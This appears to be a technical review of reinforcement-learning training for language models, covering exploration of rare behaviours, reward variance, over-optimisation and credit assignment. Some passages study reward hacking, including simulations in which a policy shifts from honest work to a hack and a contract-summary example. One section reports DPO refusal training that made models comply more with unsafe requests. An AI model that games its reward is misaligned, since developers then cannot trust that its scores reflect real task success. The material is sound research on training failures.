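Partial learning was unusual. Of the 210 runs in the rarity experiment, 138 learned to switch to the alternative tool for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

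This seems to break the condition that a model must try a behaviour before a score can reinforce it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that training reinforced a general skill, using the other tool after the usual one fails, which the model had tried successfully on other rules. The same weights serve all the rules, so the skill carried over. The condition therefore applies to the skill as the network represents it, which may be broader than the action an observer would name. The researchers have not examined the models' internals to confirm this, and all 39 rules share the same structure, which makes such sharing unusually easy.

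Prakash and Buvanesh report a comparable transfer in a pre-trained model. After training only on maps with five paths of five steps, their model solved about 65% of the maps with ten paths of ten steps, none of which it had solved before.

Near the threshold, whether a run succeeded seemed to depend on luck. The same starting model could learn the switch with one group size and fail to learn it with another. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a behaviour.

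### How an early lead can last

Luck also matters when two strategies score equally well. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that exact gradients increase the lead of the more common of two top-scoring responses. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, simulated cases in which the two start out equally common. Exact gradients would keep them equal, but with sampled rollouts, one strategy happens to come up more often in the first few updates, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. Runs from the same starting point ended with quite different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences.

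A strategy that starts out more common can also stay ahead of a higher-scoring one, though only for a while. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeded on 80% of tasks, for an average score of 0.8, while a reward hack always scored 1. If the hack started out rare enough, the policy first learned to work honestly, then switched to the hack with more training. When training used sampled rollouts instead of exact gradients, some runs found the hack early, even from starting points where exact-gradient training of the same length did not lead to hacking.

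Geodesic says these toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a real language model to mix two planted policies, then used reinforcement learning to select one. But the selected policy scored higher on the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a head start alone is enough for a policy to win.

The same reasoning could apply to motives, since two motives that produce the same actions receive the same score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an online essay, proposes that developers influence which motives a model explores during training, as well as which actions. They could do this with prompts that frame the task, by discarding rollouts that show unwanted reasoning, or by adjusting internal activations linked to character traits. These methods need not keep the model from high-scoring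 actions, so training might push against them less. The essay describes the evidence as suggestive, because existing experiments do not separate the effects of motives from those of actions. It also says these methods might change only the model's stated motives.

### Rare successes in larger language models

Experiments with pre-trained models also show that the starting rate matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in other ways too, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate directly. Models first fine-tuned on examples of the quotation learned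 it quickly, while models fine-tuned to suppress it never learned it.

However, a starting rate means little without the size and settings of the run. In the run of 6,400 groups above, a success rate of 0.5% would give nearly 500 groups with at least one success, far more than the key-and-hammer models needed.

Training may not reinforce a rare behaviour even when it is sampled and succeeds. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the scores were correct. After training with GRPO, the model proved more theorems than the original model when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had several hundred. The researchers then looked at correct proofs that the model had sampled during training. GRPO had usually raised the probability of those that were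 already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones in each group. They suspect that the optimiser causes this bias, since GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely proofs.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculated in *F-GRPO* how often a group of answers contributes to the update but includes none of a rare kind of correct answer. If the model is right half the time, and one in ten of its right answers is of the rare kind, this happens in 45% of groups of 2, 66% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32. Groups of 2 often contribute nothing because both answers score the same, while groups of 32 usually include the rare kind. Medium-sized groups are therefore the most likely to strengthen common answers at the expense of rare ones.

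Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B followed this pattern. Before training, the model could solve 70.5% of the mathematics problems in at least one of 256 attempts. After training, the share was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Correct solutions that had been rare in the original model also lost the most probability with groups of 8. The share of problems solved can fall even when the model has not lost alternative solutions to the same problem. The researchers saw similar declines in mazes scored against a single correct route, where the model must have become worse at some mazes while it improved on others.

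### Giving rare behaviours more chances

The simplest remedy is to allow more attempts. In the key-and-hammer world, 15 of 20 runs given four or eight times as many attempts learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but the fit seems to have included these runs, so that figure is not an independent forecast. By the same curve, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have a 50% chance of being learned.

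Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to all 10. This also increased the total number of attempts, but repetition helped even when the number of groups was held fixed. In that case, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when they saw each problem once, and all 10 did when they saw each problem 32 or 64 times. Practice on a problem raised the chance of success on it, which made further successes more likely. Restarting from the original model lost this progress. When eight short runs replaced one long run, at least one attempt succeeded for only 3 of 10 starting models, compared with 9 of 10 for the long run.

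More sampling is unlikely to help a model that cannot perform the behaviour at all. Adding easier problems can help, but they have to require the same skill as the hard ones. When Prakash and Buvanesh added maps with five paths of five steps to the training set, their model learned to solve the hard maps too. From maps with only two paths, it learned to explore two branches and stop, and from maps with very short paths, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither kind helped it solve the hard maps.

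*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why variety can help. In its model of an agent pursuing a target, learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial distance from a small target, but hardly depends on how many steps the agent takes before it gets a reward. When situations vary widely, the agent learns from the ones it happens to get right, and the slowdown is much milder. The model's equations are simple enough to solve exactly, but this simplicity also makes the model very unlike a language model.

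Partial credit has had mixed results. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two methods that give credit for individual reasoning steps, and both failed on the hard maps. The methods judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed, so when no attempt succeeds, every step gets the same credit. Help from stronger models that could solve the maps did not fix this. Clay and colleagues gave credit that did not depend on complete success, such as for how closely the output resembled the film quotation. They found that this can teach a model behaviours it almost never produced before.

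Shang and colleagues showed in experiments that such credit can also trap training at a mediocre response. Withdrawing the credit early may limit this risk. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that, for the first 100 training steps, got credit for each test its programs passed, and after that only for passing all of them. It improved faster and more steadily than a model rewarded only for complete success from the start.

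Demonstrations raise the starting rate directly, as with the film quotation. Gou and colleagues produced them from a model's own experience. The model attempted each of 749 software tasks several times while able to see its earlier failures, which raised its success rate from 5.3% to 76.4%. They then trained a copy to make the same decisions without seeing that record. The copy solved 51.4% of the tasks, compared with 17.7% for a model trained with PPO on 9.6 times as many attempts. Imitating the recorded attempts directly brought the rate to only 8.0%. All these figures are for the tasks the model had practised on, so they don't show whether the behaviour carries over to new ones.

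The remaining remedy is a bonus for unlikely successes. He and colleagues gave a correct proof a score of 0.75 if it was the most likely of the 32 samples, rising to about 0.99 if it was the least likely. Wrong proofs still scored zero. They also used a stronger KL penalty and a second optimisation pass over each batch. During training, the model proved 8,065 of 9,600 theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the original model. It also did better with many attempts per theorem, but slightly worse with only one or two. Part of the gain came from the second pass and stronger penalty, which led to 8,008 proofs without the bonus.

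Plyusov and colleagues used mathematics problems to compare the bonus with their own method, which gives less weight to groups in which most answers are right. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in at least one of 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
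| GRPO with a KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Bonus for unlikely successes | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| Less weight on easy groups | 38.6 | 70.3 |

The bonus recovered most of what GRPO had lost over 256 attempts, but a lower learning rate did just as well. Much of the bonus's benefit here may therefore come from changing the original model less, rather than from specifically helping rare solutions.

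## Why an accurate proxy score can still train badly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still barely improve the policy it trains. A correct ranking only requires that better answers score higher, but the size of the update also depends on how far apart the scores are, mainly among answers that the current policy has a real chance of giving.

### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

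Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, which is how often it gives the higher score to the preferred answer in a pair of answers to the same prompt. A person or a stronger model has already picked the preferred answer in each pair. Random guessing would be right half the time.

*Reward variance* measures how widely the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt are spread. It is the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the current policy, so answers the policy never gives do not affect the variance.

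Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a fair one 30% and a good one 10%. The table compares training on the ground-truth reward with training on two proxies. The last row shows the initial rate at which the average ground-truth reward rises, calculated using the policy-gradient rule for one logit per response.

| | Ground truth | Flat proxy | Rough proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of poor answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
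| Score of fair answer | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Score of good answer | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.1125 | 0.000045 | 0.0804 |
| Initial rise in ground-truth reward | 0.0338 | 0.0007 | 0.0081 |

The flat proxy's scores are 0.5 plus a fiftieth of the ground truth. Every advantage is therefore a fiftieth of what it would be under the ground truth, and training follows the same path 50 times more slowly. The rough proxy ranks the poor and fair answers in the wrong order, but the policy initially improves 12 times as fast with it as with the flat proxy.

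A proxy can also give nearly equal scores to one policy's answers and widely spread scores to another's. Suppose it scores gibberish at −1 and every sensible answer between 0.50 and 0.52. Its scores look well spread on a test set that includes gibberish, but they are nearly equal for a policy that never writes gibberish.

### Why low variance slows training

Each logit moves at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The sum of the squares of these rates is at most the reward variance, so the variance limits how fast the policy can change. This limit alone does not rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the variance is low, the gradient cannot grow quickly either.

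Their theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times longer. The result covers the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy score, and it applies to policies that write one token at a time, as language models do. It assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, and it does not guarantee fast progress when variance is high.

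Two further results use a simpler setting, in which the policy has one logit per response. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues constructed a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. The second is fast because it gives a very high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else, so it only misranks answers that training makes less likely anyway. These are extreme cases, but at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train quickly and others slowly.

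Accuracy is enough for some other uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Accurate but flat scores in a language model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixes of the policy's own answers and answers from the dataset. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged.

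The five weaker models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their reward variances, after rescaling to a common scale, were between 0.314 and 0.630, compared with 0.256 for ArmoRM and 0.111 for the flattened copy. Training on the flattened copy raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a weaker model could even raise it more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from the weaker models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

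After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but have low reward variance, which helps explain the negative correlation. In four variations with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation between variance and the gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. The experiments are much stronger evidence that accuracy is not enough than that variance can replace it.

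### The best reward model depends on the policy

Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else, but the high-scoring answer is different for each. A policy that sometimes gives the first model's high-scoring answer and almost never the second's will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second's and almost never the first's. Razin and colleagues proved that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large, even if both policies start with the same average ground-truth reward.

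They also trained several language models with four public reward models. The table shows some of the gains in ground-truth reward, along with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a common test of ranking accuracy. Two of the starting models had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and the third was Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
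|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the top RewardBench score was best for only one of the three starting models. For every starting model, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and little of that rise carried over to the ground truth.

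Reusing a reward function on a new policy can fail for a related reason. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues took reward functions learned alongside one agent and used them to train new, randomly initialised agents in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks. The new agents sometimes failed to learn the intended behaviour, so success with the original agent was weak evidence that the reward function specified the task correctly.

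### What normalising the scores fixes

In the worked example, reward variance doesn't matter under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The flat proxy is a shifted and scaled-down copy of the ground truth, so both give identical advantages after the division.

GRPO would also largely undo the flattening in the Pythia experiment, because Razin and colleagues shrank all the scores on each prompt by the same factor. They normalised each reward model's scores with a single number for all prompts, which leaves the flattened prompts flat. They repeated the experiment with a different normalisation, but it also used one number for all prompts. The flattened model's poor performance is therefore evidence about methods that do not normalise within each prompt.

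However, normalising scores within prompts did not make the reward models interchangeable. When the comparison of public reward models was repeated with GRPO, Pythia-1B gained 0.131 from GRM-Gemma-2-2B but 0.067 from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, although both had correctly ranked 70% of pairs of its own answers. The runs used only two answers per prompt, so normalising produced the same pair of advantages however small the gap between the scores. Something other than spread must therefore explain the difference, perhaps which pairs each reward model ranked wrongly. For the two Llama models, the differences between reward models were mostly within the variation between repeated runs.

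The division also amplifies errors. Suppose that on one prompt, four of eight answers are bad and score 0.2, while four are good and score 0.7. On a second prompt, all eight answers are equally good, but the reward model gives 0.70 to the four short ones and 0.71 to the four long ones. After the division, the advantages on both prompts are −1 and +1, so the update pushes the policy towards longer answers on the second prompt as hard as towards better answers on the first.

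Multiplying all the scores by a constant has a similar drawback. When the variance is low, the true gradient is small, so an estimate from a few rollouts may be mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They suggest that it might work better with more rollouts per prompt, or that developers could train reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers.

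Rescaling cannot help when all the sampled scores are the same, as they usually would be in the stalled runs that Shang and colleagues analysed. At the start of those runs, the reward variance was higher under the true scores than under the altered scores that avoided the stall. The variance under the true scores collapsed only later, so anyone choosing between the two sets by initial variance would have picked the set that trained more slowly.

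### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The effect of a score depends on the policy, so the effect of an error in the score does too. Shang and colleagues call a reward error harmful if it slows the rise in ground-truth reward, benign if it hardly affects that rise, and beneficial if it speeds it up.

Suppose a prompt asks for a contract summary, and the policy's answers currently average 0.4. A fluent summary that gets the price wrong should score 0.1. If the reward model scores it above the best summary, training can lead the policy to produce it more often than the best one, which is reward hacking. Scoring it 0.7 can also do harm, even if the best summary scores 1. If the wrong summary starts out more common than the best one, the policy can stall on it, just as it would on a mediocre response.

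Other mistakes usually do little harm. An answer that only copies the contract's first paragraph might deserve a score of 0.2 but get 0. Both scores are below the policy's average, so the update would normally make the answer less likely either way. A wrong score also has little effect if the answer is one the policy almost never gives, such as a summary in Latin.

A vague but correct summary might deserve a score of 0.6. If the policy produces it far more often than the best summary, wrongly scoring it 0 helps training by keeping the policy from stalling on it. But if the network represents the two summaries so similarly that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, the policy may need to be rewarded 0.6 for the vague one to reach the best one at all.

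The guarantee for rare answers also weakens as training goes on. Shang and colleagues proved that a wrong score on a rare answer barely changes the policy if the answer's initial probability is below a limit, but this limit shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the policy has one logit per response, the score is wrong by 1, and we want the error to shift probability by no more than one percentage point. The answer's initial probability must then be below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below about one in 24 billion for two. In real training, the error probably grows more slowly than this bound allows. Still, an error that is benign in a short run may not stay benign in a long one. For example, in Geodesic's simulations, policies that first learned honest work later switched to a rare reward hack.

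### Predicting which reward model will work

Shang and colleagues used these categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Their *harm-aware accuracy* does not penalise a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's current average, which they estimate from ten sampled answers per prompt. The policy is unlikely to move towards such answers, so the mistake is probably benign and could be beneficial. A second version also gives less weight to comparisons between answers that the policy is unlikely to produce.

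They tested these measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. The predictions became much worse when they computed the measures on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of the training prompts.

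A developer cares mainly about whether the measure picks a good reward model. The table shows how much of the best available gain they would lose by choosing the most accurate one.

| Starting model | Gain lost, ordinary accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

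Harm-aware accuracy found the best reward model for both Llama models, but the best one was the same for both, and the measure did worse than ordinary accuracy on OLMo. The adjustment hardly changed the accuracy figures for Qwen. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, and its answers probably scored so low at first that few rejected answers fell below the model's average score.

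The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of examples correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13, and produced the largest gain for OLMo. But it lowered the ground-truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945, while the other twelve reward models raised it by between 0.348 and 0.457. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to those of the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. The harm-aware measure did not predict this failure either, since four reward models that scored lower on it trained the same Llama successfully. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the ground truth, and that benchmarks often leave out the prompts and answers that matter.

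### Low error and over-optimisation

Training too hard against a reward model can make a policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones, the proxies, to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the ground-truth reward first rose and then fell, a decline known as *over-optimisation*. The ground-truth reward rose further with larger proxies.

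Later theory helps explain why a reward model that tests well can still train a policy badly. Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except for one kind of nonsense, which it scores at 1.1 when it deserves 0. If that nonsense makes up one in 10,000 test answers, the average error is about 0.0001. A policy trained for long enough could still end up writing only that nonsense. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable ground-truth reward. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. A KL penalty does not remove the problem in general.

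The result that errors on rare answers are benign applies to short enough runs, in which a policy hardly moves towards an answer it almost never gives. It is compatible with the regret result, which is about the policy that optimisation eventually produces. This difference is one reason why developers often stop after a few epochs, and why a less accurate reward model with a wider spread of scores can give better results in that time. Accuracy still helps to limit side effects. In the Pythia experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given ground-truth reward with less departure from the starting model. Damage can also appear quickly, as it did in the Llama model that lost 1.945 after only two passes through about 10,000 prompts.

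### Reward functions fitted to one algorithm

The learning algorithm matters too, even when people write the reward function by hand. Designers often add partial credit and adjust the reward values until the agent does well. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This can *overfit* the reward function to an algorithm, so that it trains better agents than an alternative does under the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but worse ones across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

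The researchers measured this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, when it is not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such functions with different learning rates, discount factors (which set how much later rewards count) and algorithms. When they ranked the functions by the agents' true scores, the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated, and some functions that worked well in one set-up worked badly in another.

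They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward function. In 68% of cases, the reward function was overfitted to the algorithm and settings the expert had chosen. In 53%, it described the task incorrectly, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would not have behaved as the expert intended. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty gives the same reward as being neither, the agent can do best by standing at the water and drinking. Many experts had treated each reward as a judgement of how good a situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole episode.

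These agents learned from scratch in a tiny world, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often developers of language models make the same mistake. But overfitting was common even though the grid world had only four numbers to tune. Overfitting also undermines comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward function with one algorithm and test another on it, the second may do worse only because nobody tuned the rewards for it.

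## When training strengthens something other than what was scored

Even a score that suits both the policy and the algorithm can strengthen something other than the behaviour that earned it. The same weights produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Most graders give a single score to a whole rollout, so a good score strengthens every step in it, including steps that did not help.

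### How one response moves another

When each response has its own logit, the logit moves at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. Shang and colleagues derive the rule for responses that share weights, which adds a *cross term*:

rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + the sum over all other responses z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

π(z) is the probability of response z, A(z) is its advantage, and φ(z) is its feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the response inside the model. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The term ‖φ(y)‖² is the inner product of y's vector with itself, so the part before the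 sum is the simpler rule multiplied by a positive number.

The cross term arises because the model computes every logit from the same weights, by taking their inner product with the response's feature vector. Each response z changes the weights along its own feature vector, φ(z), in proportion to π(z) · A(z). The logit of y rises if the sum of these changes has a positive inner product with φ(y). Reinforcing a response therefore raises the logits of responses that resemble it, and penalising it lowers them.

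A rare response barely moves its own logit, so what happens to it depends mostly on the scores of the common responses that resemble it. In the earlier worked example, the policy had three possible responses: a poor one (probability 0.20, score 0.1), a mediocre one (probability 0.79, score 0.8) and the best one (probability 0.01, score 1.0). Suppose every feature vector has length 1, and the best response's vector has an inner product of 0.6 with one of the other two vectors and 0 with the remaining one.

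| The best response resembles | Its own contribution | Cross term | Change in its logit | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.0034 | −0.0006 |
| The poor response | 0.0034 | −0.0674 | −0.0641 | −0.0013 |
| The mediocre response | 0.0034 | 0.0654 | 0.0688 | +0.00003 |

If the best response resembles the poor one, it loses probability about twice as fast as it would without the cross term. If it resembles the mediocre one, it gains a little probability. Its score is the same in all three cases.

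Sharing can also be useful, because updates carry over between problems in much the same way. This may be how a key-and-hammer model learned to switch tools under a rule where it had never tried switching. A low-scoring response can also become more likely if it is similar enough to high-scoring ones. The formula treats feature vectors as fixed, but a language model's representations change as it trains.

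### Preferred answers that become less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one while making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

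They first looked for it in a very small setting. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single word. They fine-tuned three models to give a preferred word, then trained each with DPO on one prompt. The preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was learning to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was learning to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were other spellings of "Yes".

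Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can lead it to say "Yes", as a simplified example shows. Suppose the model places words on a line from denial to assent, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. It computes each word's logit by multiplying the word's position by a number that represents its current internal state. Raising that number by 0.1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.2 and that of "No" by 0.1, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If training can change only the internal state, it must raise the number, because lowering it would make "Never" gain on "No".

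In a real model, each word has a vector instead of a position on a line. Training on a pair moves the internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. If the words are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues' theory also involves hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes as it reads each token. They reduced it to a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

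CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score compares H⁺, the sum of the hidden embeddings for the preferred answer, with H⁻, the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred answer's probability will fall further. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the embeddings freely, which is not true of a real network, so the researchers also tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the size of the fall.

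### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They sampled two answers to each request from each model, and a second model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model ranked them.

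DPO training on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much as it had lowered "Never" relative to "No", and some of the probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied had the same effect. Choosing at random between answers of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not explain the effect.

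Razin and colleagues fixed this by discarding pairs whose two answers the model represented too similarly. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. Adding an imitation term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on more varied answers, written by a range of other models and labelled by people, avoided the problem without filtering.

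Likelihood displacement is not always harmful. DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that the lost probability usually goes to acceptable answers. The danger is greater when the model already behaves well, because its two sampled answers are likely to be good in nearly the same way.

### The same effect in group-relative training

GRPO directly pushes up the probability of correct rollouts, but that probability can still rise only slightly or even fall. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight rollouts of each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they restored the original model, made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, and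 measured the change in the correct rollouts' log-probability. For a DeepSeek model tested on competition problems, the log-probability fell on a sizeable share of the problems.

To find the cause, they repeated the test without penalising wrong rollouts, and many correct rollouts gained several times as much. Gains tended to be smallest on problems where the wrong rollouts were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising every token of such a rollout also penalises the reasoning it shares with correct ones, which is the effect the cross term describes.

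Removing all the penalties made some correct rollouts gain less, and in a full training run it lowered average accuracy by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead identified the tokens in wrong rollouts whose penalties most held back the correct ones, and reduced only those penalties. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The single-update tests leave out the influence of other problems, which could reverse the losses or add to them in a real run.

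### One score for every step

*Credit assignment* is the way an update divides responsibility for a score among the steps and internal processes that produced the output. Standard GRPO doesn't distinguish between steps, so when a mistake makes an otherwise good output fail, it penalises the good steps as heavily as the mistake.

Errors in credit often cancel out, which makes them less harmful than they sound. Suppose a model opens half its rollouts with a useless phrase and succeeds half the time with or without it. In one group of eight, three of the four rollouts with the phrase might happen to be right, compared with one of the four without it. The rollouts with the phrase then have an average advantage of 0.25 before any division by the standard deviation, so the update makes the phrase more likely. In another group, the rollouts without the phrase may happen to do better, and the update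 makes it less likely. On average, a policy-gradient update directly changes the probability of a step only if that step affects the expected score, though updates to similar steps elsewhere can still change its probability through the shared weights.

The cancellation requires rollouts from the policy being updated, given the same prompt, and an algorithm that does not limit some pushes more than others. Even then, a run may be too short for chance errors to even out, and an early lucky streak can reinforce itself, as it did in Geodesic's simulations of strategies with equal scores.

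Uniform credit also does little to preserve a good habit that appears in both successful and failed rollouts. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, using models that answer questions by querying a search engine over several turns. They counted the first search in a failed rollout as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a successful one. By step 140 of training, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a correct search. GRPO penalised that search as heavily as the mistakes that came after it.

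Training then broke down. The likelihood of correct rollouts hardly changed at first, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 even though the average score was still rising. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and the model eventually produced nonsense. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. Penalties on tokens that already have a low probability have a strong effect and make related correct actions less likely too, which makes the next penalties even stronger in effect. Search results add to the problem because the model did not write them, and it tends to give lower probabilities to its own actions after reading them.

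Deng and colleagues added a loss term that penalises drops in an action's likelihood. It applies only when the action as a whole has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were 45.2% higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains over a method that tended to collapse, so they mostly reflect the benefit of preventing collapse. PPO, which estimates credit token by token, is comparatively stable on such tasks.

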